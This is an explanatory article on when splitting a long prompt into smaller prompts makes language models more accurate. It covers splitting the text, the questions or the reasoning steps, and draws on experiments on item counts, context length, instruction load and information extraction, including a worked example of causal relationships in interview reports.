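# Splitting a long prompt into smaller prompts: when it makes language models more accurate

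## What can be split, and what splitting is compared with

A large language model produces text in response to a prompt, which is text sent by a person or another program. A call consists of one prompt and its response. For a large task, such as listing everything in a stack of documents that meets some condition, a developer can use one call or divide the task among several and combine the results. Decomposition means dividing a task into sub-tasks, either within one response or across several calls. A sub-prompt is a separate call that receives only some of the input, questions or reasoning steps. The alternative is a single prompt, in which one call receives the whole input and all the instructions.

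Companies that sell access to models have often recommended splitting. Google Cloud's *Break down complex tasks into simpler prompts* says smaller prompts improve controllability, debugging and accuracy, but gives no measurements. OpenAI's *How do I create a good prompt for an AI model?* gives ChatGPT users much the same advice. Anthropic's *Chain prompts*, an older guide, recommended splitting because the more tasks a prompt contains, the more likely the company's model Claude is to drop one or do one badly. Anthropic's more recent *Prompting best practices* says Claude now handles most multistep reasoning internally, partly by delegating work to further calls of its own. It says a hand-built chain of calls is still useful when a developer needs to inspect intermediate outputs or enforce a particular pipeline, but doesn't claim that either use improves accuracy.

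In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected 57,640 prompts from public software code and counted an average of 6.85 instructions per prompt. Nearly 14% of the prompts had five or more constraints, and some had as many as 155. About a tenth of the prompting techniques they recorded were directions, within the prompt, for breaking the task into steps. The collection stores every prompt as a separate entry, so it doesn't show how often developers spread such steps over several calls.

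To test whether splitting improves accuracy, an experimenter can give the same model each task once as a single prompt and once as several smaller prompts, then score both sets of answers against the same key. The comparison is complicated because "splitting" covers several different operations and some versions of the single prompt produce much more accurate answers than others.

### Thirteen interview reports

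Suppose a researcher has 13 interview reports from a rural district and wants to find every relationship of the form "A caused B" that they support. Most of these relationships appear within a single report. For example, a bus driver says that the company cancelled the morning bus because the bridge closed in May.

Other relationships can be found only by combining two reports. In a different interview, a nurse explains that patients began missing appointments because the morning bus had stopped, but she never mentions the bridge. Only someone with both reports can trace the missed appointments back to the bridge closure. This is a cross-part link, a relationship whose evidence lies in two or more parts that a split separates. Suppose the complete answer contains 20 relationships, 16 that a reader can find within a single report and 4 that require two. These numbers are invented to keep the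 arithmetic simple.

*Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models* (2026) extracts evidence on the effects of interventions such as cash assistance from 8,029 reports on ReliefWeb, an online library of humanitarian documents. Each record contains the intervention, the outcome, the direction of the effect, the strength of the evidence and a snippet of supporting text. Experts marked 220 relations in a sample of 100 reports to build an answer key.

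### Splitting the text, the questions or the reasoning

The most obvious thing to split is the input text. The developer divides it into chunks, which are contiguous pieces of the text, and sends each one in a separate call with the full instructions. Here that means 13 calls, one per report. No call depends on another, so they can all run in parallel. But no call includes the whole input, so the one with the driver's interview doesn't include the nurse's.

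A developer can instead keep the text whole and divide the list of questions or instructions. One call asks about causes of changes in health, another about income, and another about schooling, and each includes all 13 reports. These calls also run in parallel. The health call still includes the evidence for the bridge link. Each call omits the other questions and their answers, which matters only if one answer affects another.

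Both arrangements are forms of divide-and-conquer prompting when the sub-tasks are independent, each gets its own call, and an aggregator (another call or an ordinary program) merges the answers. Practical systems often divide both the text and the questions. In a Google Cloud example about what a record shop should stock, one call counts sales in the shop's data, another counts streams in a separate dataset, and a final call uses both sets of counts to recommend about 20 records.

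Splitting the steps of the reasoning works differently because the calls normally have to run in sequence. One call might list the events in the interviews, and the next might decide which event caused which. The interface is the message passed from one call to the next. If the second call receives only the list "bridge closed; morning bus cancelled; appointments missed", it has to guess at the causes because the list doesn't include them.

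Published advice differs on whether the later call should also receive the original problem. In a Google Cloud example that analyzes customer feedback for a telephone company, the first prompt extracts the complaints, the next sorts them into categories, and the last proposes remedies. Only the first prompt contains the feedback. In a document-reading example from Anthropic, one prompt extracts relevant quotations, and the next receives both the quotations and the document. Supplying the original again is called re-grounding. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed only whether later calls received the original in a series of pipelines, and found that accuracy differed by up to 40.5 percentage points.

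### Four ways to ask the same question

In the prompts below, TEXT stands for these two sentences: "The bridge closed in May, so the company cancelled the morning bus. Without the morning bus, patients missed appointments." The question is what originally caused the missed appointments.

| Method | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting | TEXT. What originally caused the missed appointments? Give only the cause. |
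| Few-shot prompting | Text: Frost killed the blossom, so the orchard had no fruit. Without fruit, the stall closed. What originally caused the stall to close? Answer: the frost. Text: TEXT. What originally caused the missed appointments? Answer: |
| Chain-of-thought | TEXT. What originally caused the missed appointments? Work backwards through the events one at a time, then give the cause. |
| Decomposition across calls | Call 1: TEXT. What directly caused the missed appointments? Call 2: TEXT. What directly caused (answer from call 1)? |

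Direct prompting asks only for the answer. Few-shot prompting puts solved examples in the prompt before the question, and the model picks up the pattern without retraining. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 58 text-based prompting techniques, cites work in which reordering the examples moved accuracy on some tasks from below 50% to above 90%. A method that beats few-shot prompting with one arbitrary ordering may therefore not beat it with another.

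Chain-of-thought has the model write intermediate reasoning steps before its answer, within one call. The original version used worked examples that included the reasoning, while a later one only appended a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how methods organise sub-problems, treats chain-of-thought as implicit decomposition because the model works through sub-problems without listing them. The whole problem and all the earlier steps remain available as the model writes, so no information is lost between calls, but the input is also never narrowed to a single sub-problem.

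A task can be split across calls in several ways. In least-to-most prompting, the model first lists the sub-problems, then solves them in order, with all earlier answers included in each prompt. Decomposed Prompting uses examples to show the model how to send sub-problems to specialised handlers, which are often separate calls. Bu and colleagues point out that, unlike a later call in least-to-most prompting, a handler gets only its own sub-query.

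A developer can fix the split points in advance, or the model can propose them. *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (2026) contains a typical prompt for the second approach, which instructs the model to break a mathematical problem into more than three subproblems without solving it or including explanations or answers. According to Yang and colleagues, a fixed plan reduces variance and spares the model the planning but cannot adapt to an unusual input, while a plan written by the model can adapt but can also skip a step that the solution needs.

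Direct prompting and chain-of-thought prompting are less distinct than they used to be. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* explains that reasoning models generate an internal chain of thought before they respond. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* advises against adding "think step by step" to prompts for these models, because the phrase may not help and sometimes hurts. Anthropic offers no way to turn reasoning off on several current Claude models. A plain question to a reasoning model is therefore already close to a chain-of-thought prompt, so an older experiment in which splitting beat a direct answer may be weak evidence about splitting today.

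### Counting what a model finds and what it gets wrong

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. It suits mathematics problems, which have one answer each, but not an open-ended list of relationships, because there is no sensible way to count the false ones that the model correctly left out. It is also misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. For *PubMedCausal*, Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues (2026) assembled 30,000 short passages from biomedical abstracts, 13.15% of which contain a causal claim. A program that always answered "no causal claim" would score almost 87% accuracy without identifying any of the causal claims.

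For lists, researchers use recall, the share of the true items that the model finds, and precision, the share of the items it reports that are true. Suppose the single prompt returns 15 relationships from the 13 interviews and 12 of them are true. Precision is 12/15, or 80%. Recall is 12/20, or 60%, since the reports support 20. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

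In this case F1 comes to 69%.

Now suppose 13 calls, one per report, together return 25 distinct relationships, of which 15 are true. Recall rises to 75% and precision falls to 60%. F1 falls to 67% because the list now has ten false entries instead of three, even though it also has three more true ones. Someone who plans to check every entry by hand would probably still prefer the longer list, but someone who plans to feed it straight into a database would not. Calls that each read one report can find at most the 16 relationships that sit inside single reports, so recall cannot exceed 80% unless a later step combines information from different reports.

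Splitting can raise recall while lowering precision because a simple merge keeps everything that any call reports, so each extra call can add both true and false items. When a model is asked to list the causal claims in a report that has none, a tendency to list something anyway will produce an error. Kunle-John and colleagues observed this tendency in their passages. Under least-to-most prompting, one model with 32 billion parameters flagged 87% of the causal passages, but only 23% of the passages it flagged were causal. Those figures don't isolate the effect of splitting, and splitting doesn't always lower precision. In *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction* (2026), cutting charts into smaller pieces made the extracted data more complete without significantly changing overall precision. An F1 score alone would not show which of these patterns had occurred.

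All of these measures depend on what counts as a match. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) separates a relationship with the correct direction from one that is reversed, unclear or missing, and separately marks answers that are broader or narrower than the answer key. The best extraction system that Kunle-John and colleagues tested had an F1 of 0.24 when its causes and effects had to match the key word for word, and 0.68 when close similarity in meaning was enough. The answer key can also be disputed. Before adjudication, their annotators agreed on whether a causal claim was present in 90% of passages, but the agreement beyond chance was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect). Scores from different studies are therefore rarely comparable, and the difference between two methods under one scoring rule is usually more useful.

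### More calls usually mean more computation

Splitting also uses more computation, which confounds the comparison. Thirteen calls process the instructions 13 times and allow more output in total. Dividing the questions among three calls means processing all 13 reports three times. Yang and colleagues use the term test-time scaling for using more computation on a trained model to improve accuracy, and much of it involves no splitting. In self-consistency, for example, the model attempts the complete problem several times and the most frequent answer is chosen. If 13 sub-prompts produce more accurate answers than a single prompt, the cause may be the narrower prompts or the extra computation. A fair test has to allow the single prompt a comparable amount of computation, through longer reasoning or repeated attempts.

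## Why one long prompt misses things

Narrower prompts can help in themselves, apart from any extra computation, only if a model does some part of the task worse inside a long prompt than when given that part alone. A long prompt could cause this in at least three ways. It gives the model more text to read, usually more items to process, and often more instructions to follow, such as questions, definitions and formatting rules. An item is anything that needs its own judgement, such as one possible link between two events in the interviews.

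In ordinary work these loads grow together. Thirteen reports contain more text and more relationships than one, and a researcher tends to ask more questions about them. If accuracy falls as reports are added, the developer can't tell which load caused the drop or which kind of split would help. Several experiments have changed one load while holding the others roughly constant.

### More items in one prompt

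In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados gave 16 models prompts that each contained between 2 and 2,000 small items. In each of eight tasks, the model had to make one easy judgement about every item and total the results. Seven tasks involved counting: positive film reviews, technology news stories, paragraphs in English, odd numbers, names of people, uses of the word "women" in tweets, and paragraphs in which "apple" meant the company rather than the fruit. In the eighth, the model solved simple additions and subtractions and summed the answers.

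To find items that were easy in isolation, the experimenters first gave nine models each item in its own prompt and kept only the items that all nine got right. This kept at least 87% of the items in each task. The larger commercial models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, weren't used for this filtering, but they are generally stronger than the nine that were. The experimenters then drew five random sets of items at each size and marked an answer correct only if the total was exactly right. The news task stopped at 200 items because news stories are long.

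Success rates declined slightly at about 20 to 100 items and noticeably above 200. At 1,000 items no model got more than 40% of the totals right, and at 2,000 all of them were below 20%. Even on prompts with fewer than 50 items, average success was modest for items that the models could solve one at a time. It was above 60% for every task except arithmetic. Across all tasks and sizes, GPT-5 did best, at 82%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, at 38%. Shuffling the items made little difference.

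A wrong total can come from misjudging an item or from counting badly. To separate these, the experimenters had 12 of the models write a label for every item before giving the total. Some runs had wrong labels, and others had every label right but a wrong total. Above 100 items, roughly 25% to 45% of failures had both problems. A developer can eliminate the counting errors by having an ordinary program add up the labels, even if a single call still produces all the labels.

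The scoring program also couldn't read the format of nearly 30% of the responses at 2,000 items, a failure that had little to do with judgement. The experiment capped responses at 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A list of 2,000 labels uses much of that, so the cap may account for some of the collapse at the largest sizes.

The models rarely skipped items. Labels were missing in only 171 of 4,620 runs, almost all of them with 500 items or more. The model suggested working in batches in 27 of those 171 runs. But these items were numbered, and the required format had a slot for each number. A request to list every causal relationship in 13 interviews has no such slots, so if the model leaves out the bridge closure, the response doesn't show that anything is missing.

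### What 99% per item amounts to

Exact totals are a harsh measure. If a model judges each item correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent of one another, the probability that it judges all n items correctly is

P(all correct) = pⁿ

If a model gets each item right 99% of the time, it gets 20 items all right 82% of the time, 100 items 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and 200 items 13% of the time. To have a 20% chance of getting 2,000 items all right, it would need 99.92% accuracy per item. The share of perfect answers can therefore fall sharply even if the error rate per item is very small and doesn't rise with the number of items.

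A hundred separate calls that are each right 99% of the time will also all be right only 37% of the time. Splitting improves those odds only if the model is more accurate on each item when it sees fewer of them. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados used only items that nine models had already judged correctly when shown alone, which suggests that splitting would help, but they didn't run a split version of their tasks for comparison.

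For a list of relationships, the chance of finding each one (p) matters more than the chance of finding all n of them (pⁿ). A researcher who gets 99 of 100 true relationships has 99% recall and probably won't mind missing one. So the useful question about a long prompt is how much it lowers p.

Errors also tend to cluster, so they are not independent as the formula assumes. When Grok 4 Fast mislabelled anything in the multi-item experiment, it mislabelled 117 items on average, while Gemini 2.5 Flash mislabelled between five and six. For the same average accuracy, clustering leaves more runs free of errors than the formula predicts, but the runs that do have errors have many more of them.

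### Longer input with the same work

Adding items also makes a prompt longer. To check whether length was the real cause, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados padded each item with repetitions of sentences such as "The grass is green", which raised the average length from 136 tokens to 326. Success rates at a given number of items barely changed. Across the whole experiment, success had a rank correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with prompt length. Among prompts with the same number of items, the correlation with length was close to zero.

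*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a similar result from Wang and Sun. The models read a stream of updates to named values and had to report the latest value for each name. With the length of the stream held fixed, Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it tracked two names, but right less than 5% of the time when it tracked 46.

A longer prompt can make a model less accurate even when the task stays the same. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming and inserted filler between the facts of each problem and the question. In a separate test, they asked the models to recite the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them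 was 24.2% lower than without the filler.

Filler can reduce accuracy even when it contains nothing distracting. In one example, the problem states that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 blank spaces before the question, the model correctly restated the problem and worked out that x2 was 100, but then concluded that x3 couldn't be found because x2 was unknown. In another test, Du and colleagues prevented the models from attending to the filler, so the only change was a greater distance between the facts and the question. Accuracy fell by a similar amount. It also fell when the filler came first and the facts came directly before the question.

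The effect varied widely by model and task. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 percentage points on school mathematics problems, while Gemini gained about 6. On the general-knowledge questions, Claude 3.5 lost 68 points and GPT-4o lost 1. These are older models, and results this uneven don't support a fixed penalty per thousand tokens.

The results of the two padding experiments are easier to reconcile than they look, because the experiments compared different changes in length. For the two smaller models that Du and colleagues tested most fully, much of the loss relative to a very short prompt had appeared by 7,000 tokens. The padding in the multi-item experiment made each prompt only about 2.4 times as long, taking a 20-item prompt from roughly 2,700 tokens to 6,500. That experiment never compared a very short prompt with a very long one for the same items, and the paper notes that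 it didn't test extremely long inputs.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, did, with newer models. The text was an encyclopedia of 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could know the answers from training. Each question asked for one fact, such as the name of a star. Up to about 64,000 tokens, all five models answered at least 98% of questions correctly. Accuracy then began to diverge:

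| Model and length | Share of facts recalled, depending on how the text was formatted |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 tokens | 38% to 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 tokens | 85% to 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 tokens | 67% to 87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512,000 tokens | 93% to 100% |

No format was consistently best. The models also became more likely to decline to answer as the input grew. When a question contained a false claim about an entry, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 0% of the time at 2,000 tokens and 90% at 128,000. It almost never agreed with the false claim, and no model invented facts. In an extraction task, this kind of failure omits information that is in the text without adding anything false.

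Longer versions of the encyclopedia had more entries, and so more similar facts that a model could confuse with the right one. Even so, models now seem much more reliable at looking up a single fact in a long text than at processing a thousand short items.

Du and colleagues also tested a remedy that splits the task into two prompts. The first asked the model to recite the relevant evidence, and the second, which was shorter, gave it that evidence with the question. This improved GPT-4o by up to 4% on RULER, a set of long-text tests on which it already scored highly. The second step can only work if the first picks out all the evidence needed for the answer.

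### Answers near the start of the prompt

An item's position in the prompt may also matter. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (Chen, Razkenari and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that answers biomedical questions by searching a database and putting the results in the prompt. Many of the questions had several correct answers. In one configuration, the prompts contained 237 correct answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned 136 of them, or 57%. The prompts averaged about 15,000 tokens, far below the length at which newer models began to fail at looking up single facts.

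Most of the answers the model returned came from early in the prompt. It returned 94 of the 110 correct answers that appeared in the first tenth, but only 6 of the 36 in the second half. When the system fetched more search results, the share of all correct answers included in the prompt rose from 77.5% to 83.5%, but the share included in the response stayed at around 48%.

Answers at different positions in the prompt also differed in relevance and format. The search component put the most relevant documents first, so the later answers were also less obvious. After the documents came a section of bare relationships in the form "subject, relation, object", and the model returned none of the answers that appeared only there. Kutomanov summarises older experiments with less of this confounding, in which models did best with information at the very beginning or very end of a prompt and worst with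 information in the middle. Here the model also did badly with information at the end, which suggests that relevance and format explain part of the pattern.

Two of the questions point to causes other than position. One described swollen gums and asked which disease could be responsible. The prompt contained 18 correct diseases, and the model returned 4. These included periodontitis, a common gum disease that appeared a third of the way through, but not three specialised forms that came earlier. The other question, about drugs for high blood pressure, asked "What is an investigational adrenergic alpha-1 receptor antagonist". All 14 correct drugs were in the prompt, several in its first 5%, but the model returned only one. Chen, Razkenari and colleagues attribute the single answer to the question's singular wording.

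This last problem could make splitting look better than it is. Suppose a prompt asks for "the cause" of missed appointments and the model tends to give one answer per call. Thirteen calls could then return up to 13 causes, while the single prompt would usually return one. Recall would rise, but the developer could have gotten some of that gain by asking for every cause in the single prompt. A fair comparison needs a single prompt that clearly asks for a complete list.

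### More instructions at once

The third load is the number of instructions. Most experiments on it give a model a writing task with a growing list of rules that a program can check. The largest, as Kutomanov describes it, is by Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025), who asked 20 models to write a business report that included from 10 to 500 specified words. At 500, the best model included 68% of them. Some reasoning models were almost perfect up to a threshold and then deteriorated quickly, while other models declined steadily from the start. With many instructions, most errors were omissions. With 150 to 200, models were noticeably more likely to miss instructions near the end of the list, but at higher counts the errors were spread evenly across it.

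Eliav ran a similar test on newer models, giving them 10 to 160 rules for writing a short essay. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of its essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. The other four models were also at or near zero by 80 rules, regardless of how the rules were formatted.

The same arithmetic as before explains some of this decline, but accuracy on each rule seems to fall too. If errors were independent, Sonnet 5's scores would correspond to an accuracy per rule of 99.4% with 10 rules, 98.6% with 20 and 96.5% with 40. The true decline may be steeper, because five of the harder rules appeared in every prompt and the added ones were simpler, so the average rule became easier as the list grew.

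In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested models on their benchmark ManyIFEval, which keeps the writing task the same while adding one to ten compatible instructions, such as a keyword to include or a length limit. They tried to predict how often a response would satisfy all the instructions by multiplying the success rates of the individual ones. For ten instructions, the prediction was off by an average of 34 percentage points when they used success rates measured with each instruction given alone, and by 2 points when they used rates measured with each instruction given alongside nine others.

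The rate at which models followed every instruction was close to the product of the rates for each instruction, but the presence of other instructions had lowered those individual rates. In a companion test on programming, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept its lines of code within a maximum length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, but only 20% of the time when there were five more. Its ability to write working code hardly changed. Harada and colleagues also found that reasoning models did better than comparable models without reasoning, and that one of them, DeepSeek-R1, went through the instructions one by one before answering.

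### Why 41% each can mean 5.7% together

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) benchmarks 15 models on prompts with up to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 kinds. With eight constraints, models satisfied each one about 41% of the time on average, and all eight 5.7% of the time. If each constraint had an independent 41% chance of being satisfied, models would satisfy all eight only 0.08% of the time, so perfect responses were about 70 times as common as independence would predict.

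Most of the discrepancy arises because the 41% is an average over models with very different success rates. If one model satisfied 80% of constraints and another satisfied 2%, their average would also be 41%. The first would satisfy all eight constraints 17% of the time and the second essentially never, so their average joint success rate would be about 8%, even if each model's errors were independent. The actual models ranged from 12% to 80% per constraint. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives about 1.5%, most of which comes from the strongest model, GPT-5.5.

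Failures that occur together can help explain the remaining gap between 1.5% and 5.7%. A response with the wrong number of sentences breaks every constraint that depends on the sentence count. A refusal to write the text breaks nearly every constraint, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the feasible prompts that they failed. When failures are concentrated in some responses, the rest are more likely to be perfect. Some prompts also happened to combine easier constraints than others.

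Vasileva nonetheless describes the failures as nearly independent, because the typical correlation between two constraints was only about 0.07. That figure is based on the median across models, so it may not reflect a minority of models whose responses often fail as a whole. Eight constraints also form 28 pairs, so even weak correlations add up. The product rule is a reasonable guide to how joint success declines for one model, but a poor one for an average over very different models.

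As the list of constraints grew, compliance with structural constraints, such as an exact number of words or paragraphs, fell about twice as fast as compliance with vocabulary constraints. Avoiding one forbidden word remained easy even when the list was long. Compliance generally fell fastest for constraints the model had to track throughout the response.

Part of the apparent limit came from a limit on response length. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had room for a longer response, its joint success fell below 50% at five constraints instead of three. Asking a model to plan before writing, which splits the task within one response, did not consistently improve results in the three models Vasileva tried. A second call to check and revise its own work let the model handle one or two more constraints at most.

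### Which split reduces which load

Each way of splitting relieves a different combination of the three loads.

| What the developer divides | Text in each call | Items in each call | Instructions in each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text, into chunks | Less | Fewer | The same |
| The questions, with the whole text each time | The same | Fewer to report | Fewer |
| The reasoning steps | Less, if later calls don't receive the original | Depends on the step | Usually fewer |

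If each interview report gets its own call, each call covers, on average, little more than one of the 16 relationships found within single reports. The model still has to apply every definition and answer every question in each call, so if the long prompt had 40 rules, each short one does too. Splitting also changes where passages appear, since one from the middle of a long prompt may come near the start of a short one.

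Dividing the questions leaves each call with fewer relationships to report but the same amount of text to search. If each report has 3,000 words, the stack comes to roughly 50,000 tokens, and Eliav's models could still find nearly any single fact in a text of that length. The number of relationships is therefore a more likely cause of omissions than the length of the text, and dividing the questions would reduce that number in each call while keeping the nurse and the bus driver together.

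The evidence on instructions applies less directly to splitting a prompt, because all the rules in the writing experiments apply to the same piece of text. A developer can't have one call meet the word limit and another avoid the forbidden words, then merge the two essays. The calls would have to revise the same draft in turn, and a later revision might undo an earlier one. Questions about a set of interviews each have their own answer, so separate calls could answer them. The writing experiments show that a long list of demands lowers the chance of meeting each one, but only a direct comparison between a single prompt and its sub-prompts can show whether separate questions interfere with one another to the same degree.

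## Extracting facts and relationships from shorter passages and narrower questions

Information extraction turns ordinary text into records with a fixed form, such as the date and total on an invoice or a list of which event caused which. A developer can narrow each extraction call by giving the model a shorter passage or asking it for fewer things. In most experiments with shorter passages, the model finds more. Experiments with fewer questions have mixed results, which seem to depend on how closely the answers are related.

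### From a passage to a merged list

*From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) describes how GraphRAG, a Microsoft system that answers questions about large collections of documents, extracts information. A program cuts the documents into chunks and sends each one to a model with instructions to list the entities in it (people, organisations and other named things) and the relationships between them. In one sample passage, the chipmaker NeoChip, which Quantum Systems acquired in 2016, has just begun trading on a stock exchange. The model extracts both companies and one relationship: Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until NeoChip went public. The passage doesn't say when the ownership ended, so the model inferred that part.

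The program then merges the lists into a knowledge graph, a network in which each entity is a point and each relationship is a line between two points. Edge and colleagues treated two entities as the same only if their names matched exactly, so "Babbage" and "Charles Babbage" would count as separate entities. In *ATOM*, Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues (2025) use a looser rule that merges names scoring high enough on a numerical measure of similarity, but they warn that it can combine two different AI models, GPT-5 and GPT-3.5.

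Smaller chunks leave more merging to do. If each of the 13 interviews gets its own call, one call may return "the morning bus stopped" and another "the company cut the early service". A program that matches exact names would list these as two events. A longer list can therefore mean that the model found more, made more up, or reported the same thing several times.

### Shorter passages

In the best-known measurement of the effect of chunk size, from GraphRAG, GPT-4 extracted almost twice as many entity references from 600-token chunks as from 2,400-token chunks. The text was a sample of HotPotQA, a collection of questions and Wikipedia passages. Edge and colleagues counted the references but had no answer key to check them against, so the result doesn't measure precision or recall. The count probably also overstates the gain, because a company mentioned throughout a passage may produce one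 reference in a single 2,400-token chunk but four when the passage is split into 600-token chunks.

Lairgi and colleagues did have an answer key for their texts, the opening paragraphs of 1,076 New York Times articles about COVID-19 from 2020. They joined more and more of these paragraphs into one prompt and measured how completely five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, performed two tasks. In one task, the model rewrote the text as atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information and make sense alone. In the other, it extracted relationships as records with a subject, relation, object, start date and end date.

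Completeness fell with length for every model on the five-part records, and for every model except Claude Sonnet 4 on the atomic facts. Lairgi and colleagues chose chunks of fewer than 400 tokens to keep recall of atomic facts above 80%. Eliav's models could still find almost any single fact in 64,000 tokens, but here each added paragraph brought more facts to list. The instructions took about 1,400 tokens, so doubling the news text from 400 to 800 tokens would lengthen the whole prompt by less than a quarter while roughly doubling the number of facts. The number of items therefore again seems a more likely cause of the drop in completeness than length.

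Lairgi and colleagues then compared extracting relationships directly from the paragraphs with extracting them from atomic facts. Leaving dates aside, using atomic facts raised recall from 41% to 72% and F1 from 0.50 to 0.64, but lowered precision from 67% to 57%. For a text with 100 true relationships, these averages correspond to about 61 entries extracted from the paragraphs, 20 of them false, and about 126 from the atomic facts, 54 of them false. Slightly fewer than half of the added entries are true.

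Lairgi and colleagues attribute the loss of precision to inferred information. Given a whole paragraph, the model extracted only the most obvious relationships. Rewriting the paragraph as separate facts made implied information explicit, including some plausible statements that weren't in the answer key. When a record also needed the right dates to count as correct, recall rose from 18% to 35%, while precision went from 29% to 28%. Repeated runs were also more consistent with separate facts. Of all the distinct records from two runs, about 54% appeared in both, compared with about 21% when the model was given paragraphs.

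This experiment tests more than the effect of shorter passages, because ATOM rewrites the text as well as dividing it. In one of the paper's examples, the first sentence gives the date on which Real Madrid won a football final, and the second describes fans celebrating. The atomic fact about the celebration includes the date, which would be missing if the text were only split between the two sentences. The answer key may also favour ATOM, because Claude Sonnet 4 drafted it by breaking the paragraphs into atomic facts, and ATOM uses the same model to produce its own. People checked and corrected the draft key.

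A model can also quote its evidence less accurately when it reports many relationships at once. In *Every Edge Needs a Quote*, Duran, Tobler and Vallières (2026) built a graph of which hospitals use which medical software. Every relationship in it must come with a word-for-word quote from a web page. Each extraction call reads a whole page and looks for one type of relationship. The model sometimes splices a quote, joining two pieces of the page's text and dropping the words between them. It spliced 6% of quotes when a call reported one relationship and 15% when a call reported four to seven.

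Duran and colleagues observed this pattern across ordinary web pages and didn't vary the number of relationships experimentally. Pages with many customers may be harder to quote, for example because they separate each testimonial from the name of the person who gave it. A spliced quote also doesn't make the relationship false, and a program can usually repair it by finding the pieces on the page. The complete system had a precision of 94% and a recall of 71%, but these figures mostly reflect its later checks. The recall covers only relationships that the extraction calls had proposed, so it excludes any that those calls missed.

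### Passages that are too short

*Extracting Ontology-Compliant Knowledge from Scientific Text Describing Irradiated Materials* (Sbodio, Martínez Galindo and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary tests on papers about materials for fusion reactors, in which sending whole paragraphs generally worked better than sending one sentence at a time. A single sentence often lacked context that the model needed, such as which material a measurement described. However, long paragraphs could confuse the model because they mentioned many related entities. The paper gives no figures for this comparison.

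In the hospital software graph, five calls vote after extraction on whether the page supports each relationship, and each call sees at most 6,000 characters around the quote. These votes rejected 594 relationships that an earlier call had confirmed after reading the whole page, but 391 of those relationships were correct. The missing evidence was often elsewhere on the page, such as in a "Trusted by" heading above a row of company logos.

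On a separate set of 266 pages from software companies' own sites, Duran and colleagues tested the system with and without the call that reads the whole page. The system makes that call when a quote doesn't name both the hospital and the product. Including it raised recall from 36% to 81% and precision from 89% to 93%. The extra context improved both measures here because the call had only one relationship to judge, and models handle a long passage much better when they don't have to list everything in it.

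An intermediate size may also work best. *Spatiotemporal Knowledge Graphs as Persistent Scene Memory for Embodied Question Answering* (2025) built a graph from video, with several frames in each call. Later searches of the graph had better precision and recall with eight frames per call than with five or fifteen. The proposed explanation is that small groups scatter the views of one object across several calls, while large groups put too many similar objects into one. The test used only 84 questions about two recordings, and we can't infer the best number of words from the best number of frames.

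### One field at a time

A form or receipt has a known set of fields, so a developer can ask for each field in a separate call that includes the whole document. *Joint Extraction Matters* (Loem and Hosaka, 2025) compared this with asking for all the fields in one prompt, using three models that can read images and three sets of scanned receipts and forms. The single prompt got every field right in a larger share of documents for all nine combinations of model and document set. Llama 3.2 11B improved the most, from 40% with separate calls to 71% with the single prompt on one set of receipts. GPT-4o improved from 96% to 98% on the same receipts and from 79% to 97% on the forms.

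Separate calls can fail when the fields are related. On one receipt with a service charge of 100,950 and tax of 144,695, the model returned the service charge when asked only for the tax, but got all four numbers right when asked for the subtotal, service charge, tax and total together. The parts should add up to roughly the total, so each number in the joint answer helps determine the others.

To test this explanation, Loem and Hosaka changed which other fields appeared in the prompt. They used training receipts to measure how well two fields predict a third. Subtotal and total predict tax almost perfectly, while the change given and the number of menu items barely predict it. The table shows the model's accuracy on the target field when it was asked for that field alone and when it was asked for all three.

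| Target field | Other fields in the prompt | Llama 3.2 11B, alone and together | Qwen2-VL 2B, alone and together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Subtotal, total | 60%, 80% | 69%, 80% |
| Tax | Change, number of menu items | 60%, 59% | 69%, 68% |
| Cash paid | Total, change | 72%, 81% | 71%, 86% |
| Cash paid | Change, number of menu items | 72%, 69% | 71%, 60% |
| Change | Total, cash paid | 84%, 90% | 83%, 92% |
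| Change | Subtotal, tax | 84%, 82% | 83%, 84% |

Asking for related fields together helped in every case, while asking for unrelated fields together made little difference or lowered accuracy by as much as 11 points. On a set of receipts, asking for company name, address, date and total together gained at most one point on any field, and Llama's accuracy on addresses fell from 98% to 95%.

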